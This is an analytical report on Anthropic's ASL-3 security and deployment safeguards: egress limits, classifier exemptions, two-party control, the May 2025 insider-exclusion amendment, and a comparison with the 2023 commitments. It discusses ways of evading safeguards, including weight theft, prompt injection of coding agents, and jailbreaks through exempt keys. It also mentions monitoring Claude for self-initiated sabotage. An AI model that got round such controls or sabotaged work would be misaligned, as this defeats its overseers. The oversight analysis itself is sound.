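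The third item, slow treatment of risks, makes exceptions more dangerous. Suppose a faulty setting raises the limit on one machine to 10 megabits per second, and Anthropic takes two weeks to discover the error and another week to fix it. In those three weeks, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model twice. Anthropic didn't publish its response times, so this example only illustrates why it wanted to shorten them.

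Automation would help because a program can check every machine continuously and report when one stops complying, while a person checking by hand sees the settings only on the day of the check. Anthropic planned more automation, which implies that people still did some of this work by hand. It also planned more frequent outside testing, which implies that such tests were less frequent than it wanted, although it gave no figures for either.

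An attacker who can change the limits can create their own exception, so Anthropic also tightened its review of code changes in repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. It required cryptographic signatures on all changes and additional reviews on "some changes", and used Claude to help review routine ones. This is a sensible compromise for a company that changes its code constantly, but the protection depends on whether the additional reviews cover every change that could weaken a control, and Anthropic didn't say how it chose which changes get them.

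A list like this is normal for a large company's security programme, and a company that claimed to have no exceptions would be less believable. But Anthropic doesn't say how many exceptions it had or how serious they were.

### Software controls on employees' devices

An outside attacker has to get in before egress limits matter, and an employee's laptop is an obvious place to start. Anthropic protects these laptops with binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, and with endpoint detection and response, software that watches a device for suspicious activity and can stop it.

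Anthropic wrote that these tools together block "less sophisticated malware", but the standard is aimed at sophisticated attackers, who may well have more sophisticated malware.

Allowlisting works well against an unknown program that an employee downloads by mistake. It works less well against an attacker who hides malicious code in an update to approved software, misuses a legitimate tool already on the laptop, or steals an employee's login and uses it elsewhere. Anthropic had other defences against these methods, such as checks on the software it uses and hardware security keys. An infected laptop also doesn't give an attacker the weights directly, because an employee needs a second person's approval to access them. The admission therefore concerns one of several layers, but Anthropic didn't say how well the others would stop the more sophisticated malware that gets past allowlisting.

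AI coding tools make the layer harder to maintain. An allowlist can control whether a coding assistant starts, but it has much less control over the code the assistant writes and runs. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most of its employees who used Claude Code, its coding assistant, automatically approved code changes and simple commands. Some, but not all, of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

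An outsider could try to exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in a web page or software library, for example, that a model mistakes for instructions. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that Claude Opus 4 was susceptible to prompt injection in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines whether the model might take harmful actions. Such an attack could in principle get an approved program to do what an unapproved one could not.

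By February 2026, Anthropic had another model checking some of Claude Code's actions. For more than 90% of employees, it examined at least 10% of code edits and commands, along with the steps that led up to them. In an early test with 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, it caught 91%. Anthropic built this check to catch Claude misbehaving on its own initiative, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well it would catch outsiders trying to steer Claude.

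### Security staff

The Security Standard has a criterion for resources. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related areas. In May 2025 the share was 5.2%, which Anthropic described as fulfilling the commitment.

This is correct, but only just. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 employees, two more than the minimum. If that company hired 41 people for other work, the share would fall below 5%. A fast-growing company therefore has to keep hiring security staff to stay in the range. The figure also includes "security-adjacent" roles, which Anthropic doesn't define, so a stricter count might have put the share below 5%.

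The share is also weak evidence of how secure the weights were, because fifty very good engineers may achieve more than a hundred average ones, and some of the staff protect customer data or other assets. It gives some context for the list of remaining work, since resolving exceptions, shortening response times and automating checks all take skilled people, and Anthropic had about as few of them as its policy allowed for.

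### What the audits covered

The standard requires Anthropic to have plans to audit both the design and the implementation of its security programme. A design audit checks whether a control would work if everyone followed it. An audit of implementation, or operating effectiveness, checks whether the control works on a sample of real systems. An auditor who studies only the design could approve a rule that limits outbound data on every machine and miss a machine that has an exception.

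In May 2025, Anthropic said that outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic didn't say what they suggested, or whether anyone had audited the revised controls once they were running.

Anthropic had also earned several security certifications that require audits, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit tests whether controls worked over a period of time, so outsiders had checked at least part of the company's security in practice. But these certifications cover general information security. They don't show that an auditor tested the new egress limits, and Anthropic didn't claim that one had.

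Anthropic promised outside reviews of its risk assessments, of changes to its security measures, and of how well those measures worked. It also said it would keep hiring penetration testers and red-teamers to simulate attacks. They are in some ways better than auditors at finding exceptions, because they look for any attack that works and aren't restricted to a list of controls.

The policy required only plans for audits, so Anthropic could satisfy this criterion before an outsider had tested the finished controls. The expectations that follow are more demanding and include independent checks of the threat model, an audit of a sample of the controls in operation, and regular tests by well-known experts. Anthropic gave evidence of work in each of these areas, but for the operation of the new ASL-3 controls it mostly described what it intended to do.

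### What Anthropic has said about egress limits since

The February 2026 Risk Report lists egress limits first among ten notable security controls. Anthropic no longer called them preliminary, and wrote that they made attempts to take the weights slower and easier to detect.

That claim is weaker than the May 2025 goal. Almost any limit makes a theft slower and easier to detect, but Anthropic had wanted limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish undetected. Nine months later, it didn't say it had reached that level, and it still didn't state the limits' rate or coverage. The new wording suggests that the limits had become an established part of the company's security, but it doesn't show that they were tight enough.

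Anthropic also described controls that block some ways around its limits on outbound bandwidth. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which should stop a thief from copying them to another account with the same provider. Another rejects operations on sensitive systems from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. People with privileged cloud access also have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires.

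On this basis, Anthropic said it believed most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights, except for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. It gave no test results to support this. The company's August 2026 Risk Report has a newer account of weight security. The online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says cyber capabilities drove changes throughout that report, including in its appendix on weight security. The February wording on egress limits may therefore no longer be the company's latest.

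In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of how its work would function under extreme security, including isolated networks with limited remote connections. Another of the several candidate projects would have let staff use models only through a controlled interface, without handling the raw weights, so that there were fewer places to steal them from. Anthropic says that by April it had chosen the simulation and a project on verifying its models' outputs.

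In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the simulation from 15 May to 30 September to free people for more general security improvements. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explained that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. A year earlier, it had said it might eventually need such networks.

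By 19 October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It reported that it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production, and it planned to run some models for inference (producing answers) in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

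This is the clearest progress on the gap Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025. A system that answers customers can't be completely cut off, since the answers have to reach them, but it can have a single narrow exit that Anthropic monitors closely. This is much like a stricter egress limit. Anthropic hasn't said which models it will isolate, or whether it will do the same for research, where staff need more varied access to the weights.

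For its project on verifying outputs, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. The company now attaches digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally. The project's stated purpose is to detect tampering with a model. If a similar check covered everything that left through the customer channel, a thief would also have much less room to hide stolen weights among ordinary answers. Anthropic hasn't said it plans to use the technique this way.

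Anthropic's goal for the remaining security work, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The improvements are meant to make its internal systems much harder to compromise. Anthropic's summary of the goal describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link", which is also why exceptions are dangerous. A strong majority may therefore not be enough, because the unfinished improvements could include the weakest link. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the goal because it was building more of its own. This addresses a gap left by egress limits, which don't protect against someone walking out with a disk.

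Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and have AI systems search them for signs of theft, sabotage and other security threats. If this helps the company notice intruders sooner, the same egress limits will protect the weights better. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes just over nine days. An intruder could finish before Anthropic noticed if detection took two weeks, but the company would have more than eight days left to stop the theft if it noticed within a day.

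## Who was given access past the safeguards, and which insiders were left out of scope?

Some people have to get past Anthropic's classifiers and limits on outbound data to do their work. A vaccine researcher may need answers that the biology classifiers would block, and some of Anthropic's staff have to handle the weights. In both cases, Anthropic relies on deciding whom to trust and then monitoring what they do. In May 2025, it disclosed little about how well this worked for customers. Eight days before launch, it also changed its policy so that it no longer had to show that the weights were safe from the employees best placed to steal them.

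### How customers get exemptions

Anthropic lets some customers use Claude without some or all of the classifier blocks. In the activation report, Anthropic explained that legitimate science sometimes needs the same capabilities as a harmful project, and that blanket restrictions might hinder it. Biologists had particular reason to ask for exemptions because most of the classifiers' false positives affected them.

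To qualify for an exemption, a customer must have an established relationship with Anthropic. Staff then check manually that the organisation is legitimate, takes basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. Once they approve the customer, Anthropic lifts certain blocks and continues to monitor how the customer uses Claude. It can switch the classifiers back on if it finds possible misuse or use outside the exemption's scope.

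Exemptions also support the other safeguards. In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic argued that people had limited incentives to look for jailbreaks, partly because anyone whose legitimate work the classifiers blocked could apply for an exemption. A biologist with an exemption doesn't need to look for a jailbreak, and so won't post one where an attacker could find it.

The two reports differ on how much an exemption removes. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote of "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". In the other report, it wrote of models "whose output isn't restricted" by the classifiers. Under the first description, a virologist who studies influenza might get answers about influenza but still be blocked from getting answers about smallpox. Under the second, an approved customer would face no blocks, which would make the account far more useful to an attacker.

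### What an attacker could do with an exemption

Anthropic named two ways an attacker could exploit an exemption. The company might approve a malicious customer, or the attacker might take advantage of an honest one, for example by stealing its API key.

Anthropic didn't say that exempt customers get a model without refusal training, so Claude would presumably still try to refuse a request for help with a weapon. But refusal training alone often fails to stop publicly known universal jailbreaks. Someone with an exempt key could copy one from the internet, and no classifiers would block it. Their access might last for weeks, and the bug bounty would not reveal it because there would be no new technique to report.

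Anthropic judged this route unlikely overall. It relied on its vetting, security requirements for exempt customers, monitoring of their use, and search for leaked keys.

Vetting is a good defence against malicious applicants, because an amateur planning an attack would need an established organisation with a clean record, and few have one. It is weaker against someone who already works at an approved laboratory, since Anthropic described checks on the organisation and not on each person there. Anthropic also didn't say whether customers must restrict which staff can use the exempt access.

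Vetting does not protect against a stolen key, and the firms that search for leaked keys are unlikely to find one that the thief keeps private. The remaining safeguard is monitoring, which is harder for exempt accounts than for ordinary ones. A question about a dangerous pathogen that would stand out in a travel agency's account looks like routine work in a virology laboratory's. A sudden change in the number or topics of requests might still reveal the theft.

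### What Anthropic didn't disclose about exemptions

In May 2025, Anthropic didn't publish how many customers were exempt, its detailed criteria for exempting them, or how many applicants it had turned down. It also gave no error rate for its vetting and didn't say whether it had ever withdrawn an exemption.

The number of exempt organisations matters because a small risk for each one can add up. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking its key in a given year, and the leaks are independent. With 10 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 50, it is about 64%. These figures greatly overstate the danger of an attack, because most leaked keys would never reach anyone who wanted a weapon. But readers can't assess the word "unlikely" without knowing roughly how many exemptions Anthropic had granted.

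Anthropic had reason to keep its detailed criteria secret, since publishing them would help a malicious applicant prepare, but it is harder to see how an attacker could have used the total number of exemptions.

The undisclosed details also bear on whether Anthropic met the policy. The trusted-user criterion requires Anthropic to establish criteria for granting exemptions and to demonstrate that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". In the activation report, Anthropic claimed to have met the goal of establishing criteria. For the criterion as a whole, the deployment safeguards report refers readers to a two-sentence passage on access controls. The closest Anthropic comes in public to demonstrating equivalent assurance is its judgement that abuse of an exemption is unlikely. The unredacted report may have a fuller argument.

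Anthropic can't fill this gap with its red-teaming results, because it tested how hard the classifiers are to bypass, and exempt customers don't have to bypass them. The policy's red-teaming criterion covers only "generally accessible systems". For trusted users, Anthropic requires a combination of access controls and monitoring, so the case for exemptions depends entirely on how well those work.

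The policy mentions log retention as one control that could help, but Anthropic didn't say whether exempt customers must let it keep logs. If a customer could combine an exemption with a zero-retention agreement, neither the classifiers nor a later log review would reveal misuse.

### Exemptions since May 2025

By February 2026, Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions and had become slightly less confident that nobody would abuse one. Each new exemption adds to the risk because it gives attackers another organisation to infiltrate or steal from.

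Anthropic had also given offline monitoring less priority by then. It may still have watched exempt customers closely, because they are a small fraction of its users. If it didn't, it had weakened the main defence against misuse of a stolen key while planning to exempt more customers, whose keys would be worth stealing.

Anthropic rewrote its policy that month and kept access controls as a commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. These protections include access controls, classifiers and security.

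Contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms are the largest group known to have had access to Claude without classifiers. They had it during the eleven-month lapse, without needing exemptions. Even careful vetting of applicants for exemptions wouldn't prevent this, so Anthropic also has to check that nobody gets the same access by accident.

### How two-party control protects the weights

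Anthropic's employees can do more damage than an exempt customer if they can reach the weights, because a stolen copy has no classifiers and Anthropic can't switch them back on. Its main control over this access is two-party control, under which no employee can get to the weights alone. As Anthropic described it in May 2025, the process has four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are.
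2. They give a reason for needing access.
3. A second person approves the request when the employee makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

The hardware key stops a thief who has only an employee's password. The approver can check the stated reason, and a thief who takes over one account still needs a colleague's approval.

The time limit also makes access to the weights easier to monitor. Suppose 100 employees each need access for four hours a week. If they all had permanent access, security staff would have to watch 100 accounts around the clock. With temporary access, only two or three accounts on average could reach the weights at any given time, and any activity from the others would be suspicious.

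Anthropic had already recommended two-party control in *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, two months before the first version of the RSP. It said every frontier AI developer should adopt the control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy its models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys, and noted similar rules in manufacturing and finance. It thought that even small companies could do this, and said it was putting the control in place itself.

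The process Anthropic described in May 2025 is very similar, but it covers only access to the weights. Anthropic didn't say in that description how far it had extended the rule to the other systems. In October 2024, it was still planning to remove standing access to the weights.

### What a second approver cannot stop

Two-party control works only if at least one of the two people is honest and paying attention. How easily a thief could get approval from an accomplice depends on who picks the approver, which Anthropic didn't explain. Suppose 200 people can approve requests and one of them is the accomplice. If the thief can choose, the accomplice approves every request. If the system chooses at random, each request has a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the accomplice and otherwise goes to a colleague who might ask questions.

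An honest approver can also be deceived. Employees who work with the weights know which reasons are routine and can copy one from a recently approved request. Approvers rarely see a malicious request, so they have little practice recognising one. If an approver handles 20 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, they will see one about once every two working years. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests may well stop reading them carefully.

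Approval also comes before the employee does anything, so someone who gets permission to fix a fault can fix it and then start copying files. The limits on outbound data restrict how much they could steal. At 10 megabits per second, a thief with an eight-hour permission could send only 36 gigabytes, less than 4% of a one-terabyte model. The exceptions and bypasses that Anthropic said it still had to reduce could also undermine two-party control, by letting an employee reach the weights without having to deceive an approver.

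Even so, two-party control makes theft much harder for one dishonest employee, who must recruit or deceive a colleague and leaves a record either way. In the 2023 post, Anthropic wrote that major technology companies used such controls to reduce insider risk and defend against the most advanced attackers. By the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had excluded many of those insiders and attackers from the standard's scope.

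### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Version 2.2 of the RSP still lists "internal employees" among the people from whom Anthropic must protect the weights, but a footnote excludes some of them. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an insider had to be both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence to be excluded. The amended footnote excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised.

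Anthropic also used "sophisticated" in an unusual way, to describe an insider's access rather than skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The table applies these definitions to four hypothetical employees.

| Employee | Explicitly excluded before 14 May 2025? | Excluded afterwards? |
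|---|---|---|
| A former professional hacker in the finance department, who can't request access to systems that process weights | No | No |
| A new researcher with no security skills, who can request access for a few hours | No | Yes |
| A receptionist with no access or special skills, who works for a foreign intelligence service | Probably not | Yes |
| An expert engineer with access, who works for a foreign intelligence service | Yes | Yes |

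The former hacker could do far more with a computer than the researcher, but counts as a basic insider, so Anthropic must protect the weights from the hacker. It does not have to show that it can protect them from the researcher.

The amendment probably made little practical difference in the receptionist's case, because the standard's main text, which it left unchanged, already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and gave "insider compromise" as an example of their methods. The change mainly affects people like the researcher, who have access but no connection to any state.

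Anthropic built two-party control for these same people. Only people who can request access need a second person's approval, and the footnote classes all of them as sophisticated. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to show, for the purposes of ASL-3, that the control would stop them. If a researcher tricked an approver and stole the weights, Anthropic would not necessarily have failed the standard.

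The control still has to work against outsiders such as organised criminals, who remain in scope and often break in by taking over an employee's account. Measures that protect the weights from a criminal using the researcher's account will also hinder the researcher. They will be less effective against the researcher, who has the security key, knows the colleagues who approve requests, and can answer their questions convincingly.

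### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" on its policy page. In the policy's changelog, it gave one reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required the ASL-3 Security Standard.

Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3, its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to give that many people access, and it argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model don't significantly change the risk.

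The first half of this is plausible. Someone who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to be among a small number of employees at an AI company, and an employee who stole the weights would risk prison. But if even one thief published the weights, many people would have an unguarded model. Anthropic considered such a case in the deployment safeguards report and judged it unlikely, partly because the weights are difficult to steal, but that reason is weakest for people who can already request access to them.

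The other threshold, AI R&D-4, concerns a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold generally comes from the AI system itself, which might sabotage the company's work from inside, and doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

This leaves out the value of such a model to others. A less careful developer could use a stolen copy to speed up its own research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic didn't have to move beyond ASL-3 security on these grounds until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which it put at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute within a year. The insider exclusion could therefore apply to models far more capable than Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that crossing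 it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

### The criticism

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its standard at the last minute in order to meet it (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts). Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get the relevant access or what it meant by "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt thought the phrase could cover a large share of the staff if it applies to everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

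In that case, he also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected from organised criminals, because they often use an insider's access. He added that one of the easiest ways for employees to judge their company's security is to ask themselves how they would steal the weights. But if the standard excludes theft by employees, one who sees an easy way to do it can't complain that the company is breaking its policy.

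Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its own policy until 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. He suspected that the protections ready for Claude Opus 4 met the new wording but not the old, since Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to change it.

He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary protections that met the old wording but cost too much to maintain. A late security review might have found a weakness, which Anthropic then covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. The policy allows interim measures that provide the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights in an isolated network. Or Anthropic might have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the amendment, though that would have left eight days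 before release.

The timing supports Greenblatt's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had been planning ASL-3 protections since soon after it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it had time to work out whether it could meet the earlier wording. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it thought protection against these insiders was unnecessary, but not why it made the change that week or whether it had complied with the earlier wording.

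Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for the weapons threshold, but considered the exclusion much harder to defend for AI R&D. He also thought most other companies had worse policies, and gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes. Anthropic deserves that credit, and the word "quietly" is only partly accurate, since anyone who checked its policy page could read the new footnote beside the old one. Readers of the launch announcement learned that Anthropic wanted to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but not how recently it had excluded them.

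The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) on the same day, arguing that Anthropic had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. He was particularly concerned with an older promise about defining ASL-4, which Anthropic had dropped in an earlier revision.

### Are cloud companies' employees insiders?

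In November 2025 a second dispute showed how unclear the footnote was. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka pointed out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams. Copies of Claude's weights are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of these companies approved, a team could get physical access to the machines, and Habryka believed a competent team could then extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

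Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and made no exceptions for cloud partners. According to Habryka, he later added that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Another commenter from Anthropic, whom Habryka calls Holden, also said the amendment put this threat out of scope.

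That answer works only if "insider" includes people at other companies. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, as had everyone he asked. He estimated that this reading would leave 50 to 100 people out of scope, while including everyone at a cloud company with access to the machines would leave out 2,000 to 3,000. Holden doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

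But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and a technician can have access to a machine without being authorised to see the weights on it. Holden had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded the definition as it did. Holden then counted partner companies' employees with only physical access as in scope after all, and believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Holden noted that this was an impression and that others made the decision.

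If people who worked on these questions at Anthropic were unsure what the definition covered, outsiders could hardly have checked whether the company complied with it. Whether technicians are in scope determines whether Anthropic has to show that someone standing next to the machine can't get the weights out of it.

The commenters disagreed about whether anyone could. One cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data, and an independent review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in the system. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent this. He took the paper to mean that data centres weren't yet taking those measures.

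Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He wanted Anthropic to hold to its policy as written. There is a strong case for treating this as a minor risk, since a cloud company would be committing a crime against its own customer. It would have been simpler for Anthropic to state that it did not aim to protect the weights from the companies hosting them.

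### What has changed since

Holden promised to argue for a clearer definition in the next version of the policy, which was 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic still made an exception for sophisticated insiders. It has revised the policy three more times, and its summaries of those revisions don't mention insiders.

In the May 2025 footnote, Anthropic said it was "committed to further enhancing these protections" as it prepared for higher security levels. It set no date and didn't say what the improvements would be. Some of its later work should help, such as the hourly logins for people with privileged cloud access. The automated search of development records that Anthropic plans for 2027 could catch what a second approver can't, because it would examine what employees did after getting permission.

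## How do the gaps compare with the commitments of September 2023?

Anthropic revised its policy three times between promising ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and applying them in May 2025, and the insider amendment was the last of these revisions. The commitments in version 1.0 were much more specific than the criteria Anthropic measured itself against at launch, and some of the gaps it acknowledged look different when compared with those commitments. For example, Anthropic promised in 2023 that the inputs and outputs of any ASL-3 model would be kept for at least 30 days, but in 2025 it wrote that privacy constraints limited its monitoring of conversations.

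Comparing the two texts can show whether the 2025 safeguards did what Anthropic had promised in 2023, but not whether Anthropic broke its policy, because version 2.0 had replaced the original text in October 2024. Whether the 2023 promises still bound the company depends partly on when each fell due.

### What ASL-3 required in version 1.0

Anthropic originally used "ASL-3" for models as well as for safeguards. A model qualified if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, either immediately or after further training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also qualified if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic dropped self-copying as a trigger in version 2.0 because it no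 longer thought that the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3.

Version 1.0 had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to put containment measures, mostly about security, in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures in place before anyone, including its own staff, used one. It expected the most important of these to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and Claude Opus 4 came out 20 months later.

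In the table, "replaced" means that Anthropic had adopted a different requirement and published nothing showing that it still met the original one. "Not publicly verifiable" means that the safeguard may well exist, but outsiders can't confirm it.

| Commitment in September 2023 | Position in May 2025 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| World-class experts fail to get seriously enabling CBRN information | Testers found a few jailbreaks, mostly with degraded answers; no published expert hours | Not publicly verifiable |
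| Experts also fail on cybersecurity | ASL-3 safeguards cover only the capability that triggers them | Replaced |
| Red-team every form of access, including fine-tuning | No separate results for each form | Not publicly verifiable |
| Use classifiers or similar tools to detect catastrophic misuse | Real-time classifiers for biology, plus offline monitoring | Met |
| Keep customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days | "Any necessary retention" | Replaced |
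| Log and monitor all internal use for 30 days | Neither report covers it | Not publicly verifiable |
| Give only vetted users with strong security access to dangerous capabilities | Vetting, with "basic security measures" | Met in part |
| Disclose vulnerabilities and incidents to other laboratories | Some sharing through an industry body | Met in part |
| Patch dangerous flaws promptly, for example within half the time to catastrophe | Often 1–10 days, but weeks to months for fundamental flaws | Met in part |
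| Make theft of the weights by non-state attackers unlikely | Claimed, without test results | Not publicly verifiable |
| Make theft by states significantly expensive | State programmes that target Anthropic are out of scope | Replaced |
| Restrict training secrets to those who need them | Neither report says whether Anthropic does this | Not publicly verifiable |
| Limit the number of inferences per set of credentials | Neither report mentions it | Not publicly verifiable |
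| Publish a fuller list of ASL-3 security measures | A selection from more than 100 new controls | Met in part |
| Have security in place before training past the trigger | No published dates | Not publicly verifiable |
| Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model | Thresholds published in March 2025, but not the promised tests | Met in part |

Anthropic clearly met only one of the sixteen commitments, but outsiders can't check seven of the others, so the table doesn't show that it failed most of them. The classifiers go beyond what it promised in 2023, because they can block an answer as well as detect misuse. They covered only biology at launch, but Anthropic's older detection tools still applied to other topics.

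### Did the experts fail?

Under version 1.0, world-class experts and prompt engineers had to test the model with its safeguards on and fail to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The result depended on both the quality of the information and how often they could get it, so an occasional jailbreak with poor answers wouldn't have counted against the model.

Testers found a few jailbreaks before launch. Anthropic said the answers these produced were highly degraded in most cases, though this varied. To pass the 2023 test, it would have had to show that even the better answers gave little real help, or that experts failed once it had fixed the flaws. It said it had effective fixes for all of them but published no retest results.

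In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also expected experts in each specific threat, rather than students or generalists, to spend many dozens of hours testing each topic. The people in its public challenge and bug bounty were good at jailbreaking, but they could get a model to describe a procedure without knowing whether it would work in a laboratory. Anthropic had biosecurity experts test what Claude Opus 4 could do, but didn't publish how long such experts had spent trying to defeat the launch safeguards.

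Anthropic did run one experiment of a kind suggested in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an uplift trial comparing how people with roughly the skills of a real attacker perform with and without the model. This is the right sort of evidence, but the trial had only 24 participants, all novices, and tested only one jailbreak.

Anthropic departed more clearly from its 2023 commitments on cyber misuse. In 2023, any ASL-3 model had to pass the test on cyber misuse as well as on CBRN weapons, regardless of which danger had put it in that class. By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required safeguards only for the capability that had triggered them, and for cyber operations it promised only testing before or after release. The narrower requirement saves effort if a model is weak at cyber attacks, but neither May 2025 report describes experts trying and failing to get catastrophic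 cyber help from Claude Opus 4.

### Thirty days of logs

Version 1.0 required logs of all inputs and outputs of an ASL-3 model to be kept for at least 30 days, so that they were available in an emergency. Business customers could keep the logs themselves, for example in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic also said it would explore exceptions for some low-risk uses where it could guarantee safety.

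The 2023 log-retention rule had disappeared by May 2025. The criteria in version 2.2 mention only "any necessary retention of logs", which lets Anthropic decide what is necessary. Some customers used Claude under zero-retention agreements, which would still have satisfied the 2023 rule if the customer kept its own copy of the logs. If nobody kept a copy, the agreement would have had to fall under one of the rule's low-risk exceptions, and Anthropic didn't present zero retention as one.

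Anthropic has since returned to something very close to its original 2023 promise, but Claude Opus 4 came out between the 2023 rule and the new one. The new rule, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models, also sets a period of 30 days. The alternative it announced that September lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, as version 1.0 did.

Version 1.0 was stricter about internal use, including the use of models to produce training data. It required Anthropic to log all internal use, keep the logs for 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world. The two May 2025 reports deal almost entirely with customers, so they don't show whether Anthropic was doing this.

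The later lapse on the human-feedback platforms, where both the classifiers and the logging were off, suggests that Anthropic wasn't meeting version 1.0's monitoring requirement everywhere. The conversations must have been stored somewhere, because Anthropic later had a model check them, so it may have met the 30-day retention requirement by accident. But it can't have been monitoring them as required, or it would presumably have noticed that the classifiers were off.

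### Half the time to catastrophe

The 2023 rule on repairs was unusual because it tied the deadline for fixing a flaw to how soon the flaw could lead to catastrophic harm. Once told of a flaw that enabled such harm, Anthropic would fix or mitigate it promptly, "e.g. 50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". By that measure, if an attacker would need 60 days, Anthropic would have 30. The 50% figure was only an example of promptness, but a summary table in the same policy also promised "maximum jailbreak response times".

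The table applies this limit to the repair times that Anthropic gave in May 2025, for attacks that take from two weeks to three months:

| Shortest realistic time to catastrophe | Half-time limit | Ordinary repair (1–10 days) | Fundamental flaw (weeks to months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7 days | Sometimes too slow | Too slow |
| 6 weeks | 21 days | In time | In time only if very quick |
| 3 months | About 45 days | In time | In time if it takes about six weeks or less |

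A ten-day repair meets the limit if an attacker needs at least 20 days, so ordinary repairs would usually have met it. A fundamental flaw that took 60 days to fix would meet it only if the attacker needed at least 120 days. If the attacker needed less time, Anthropic would have needed a temporary measure, such as blocking a whole topic or restricting access to the model, until the new defence was ready.

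The rule is also weak because the clock starts only when Anthropic learns of the flaw. Suppose an attacker with a 60-day project starts using a jailbreak on day 0. If Anthropic learns of it on day 20 and takes the full 30 days allowed, it cuts the attacker off on day 50. If it learns of it on day 35, it can meet its deadline and still be five days too late. The deadline therefore guarantees a fix in time only if Anthropic learns of the flaw in the first half of the project. Version 1.0 covered detection failures, but the human-feedback lapse could still have gone on for eleven months without breaking the rule, because the clock would not have started until Anthropic noticed it.

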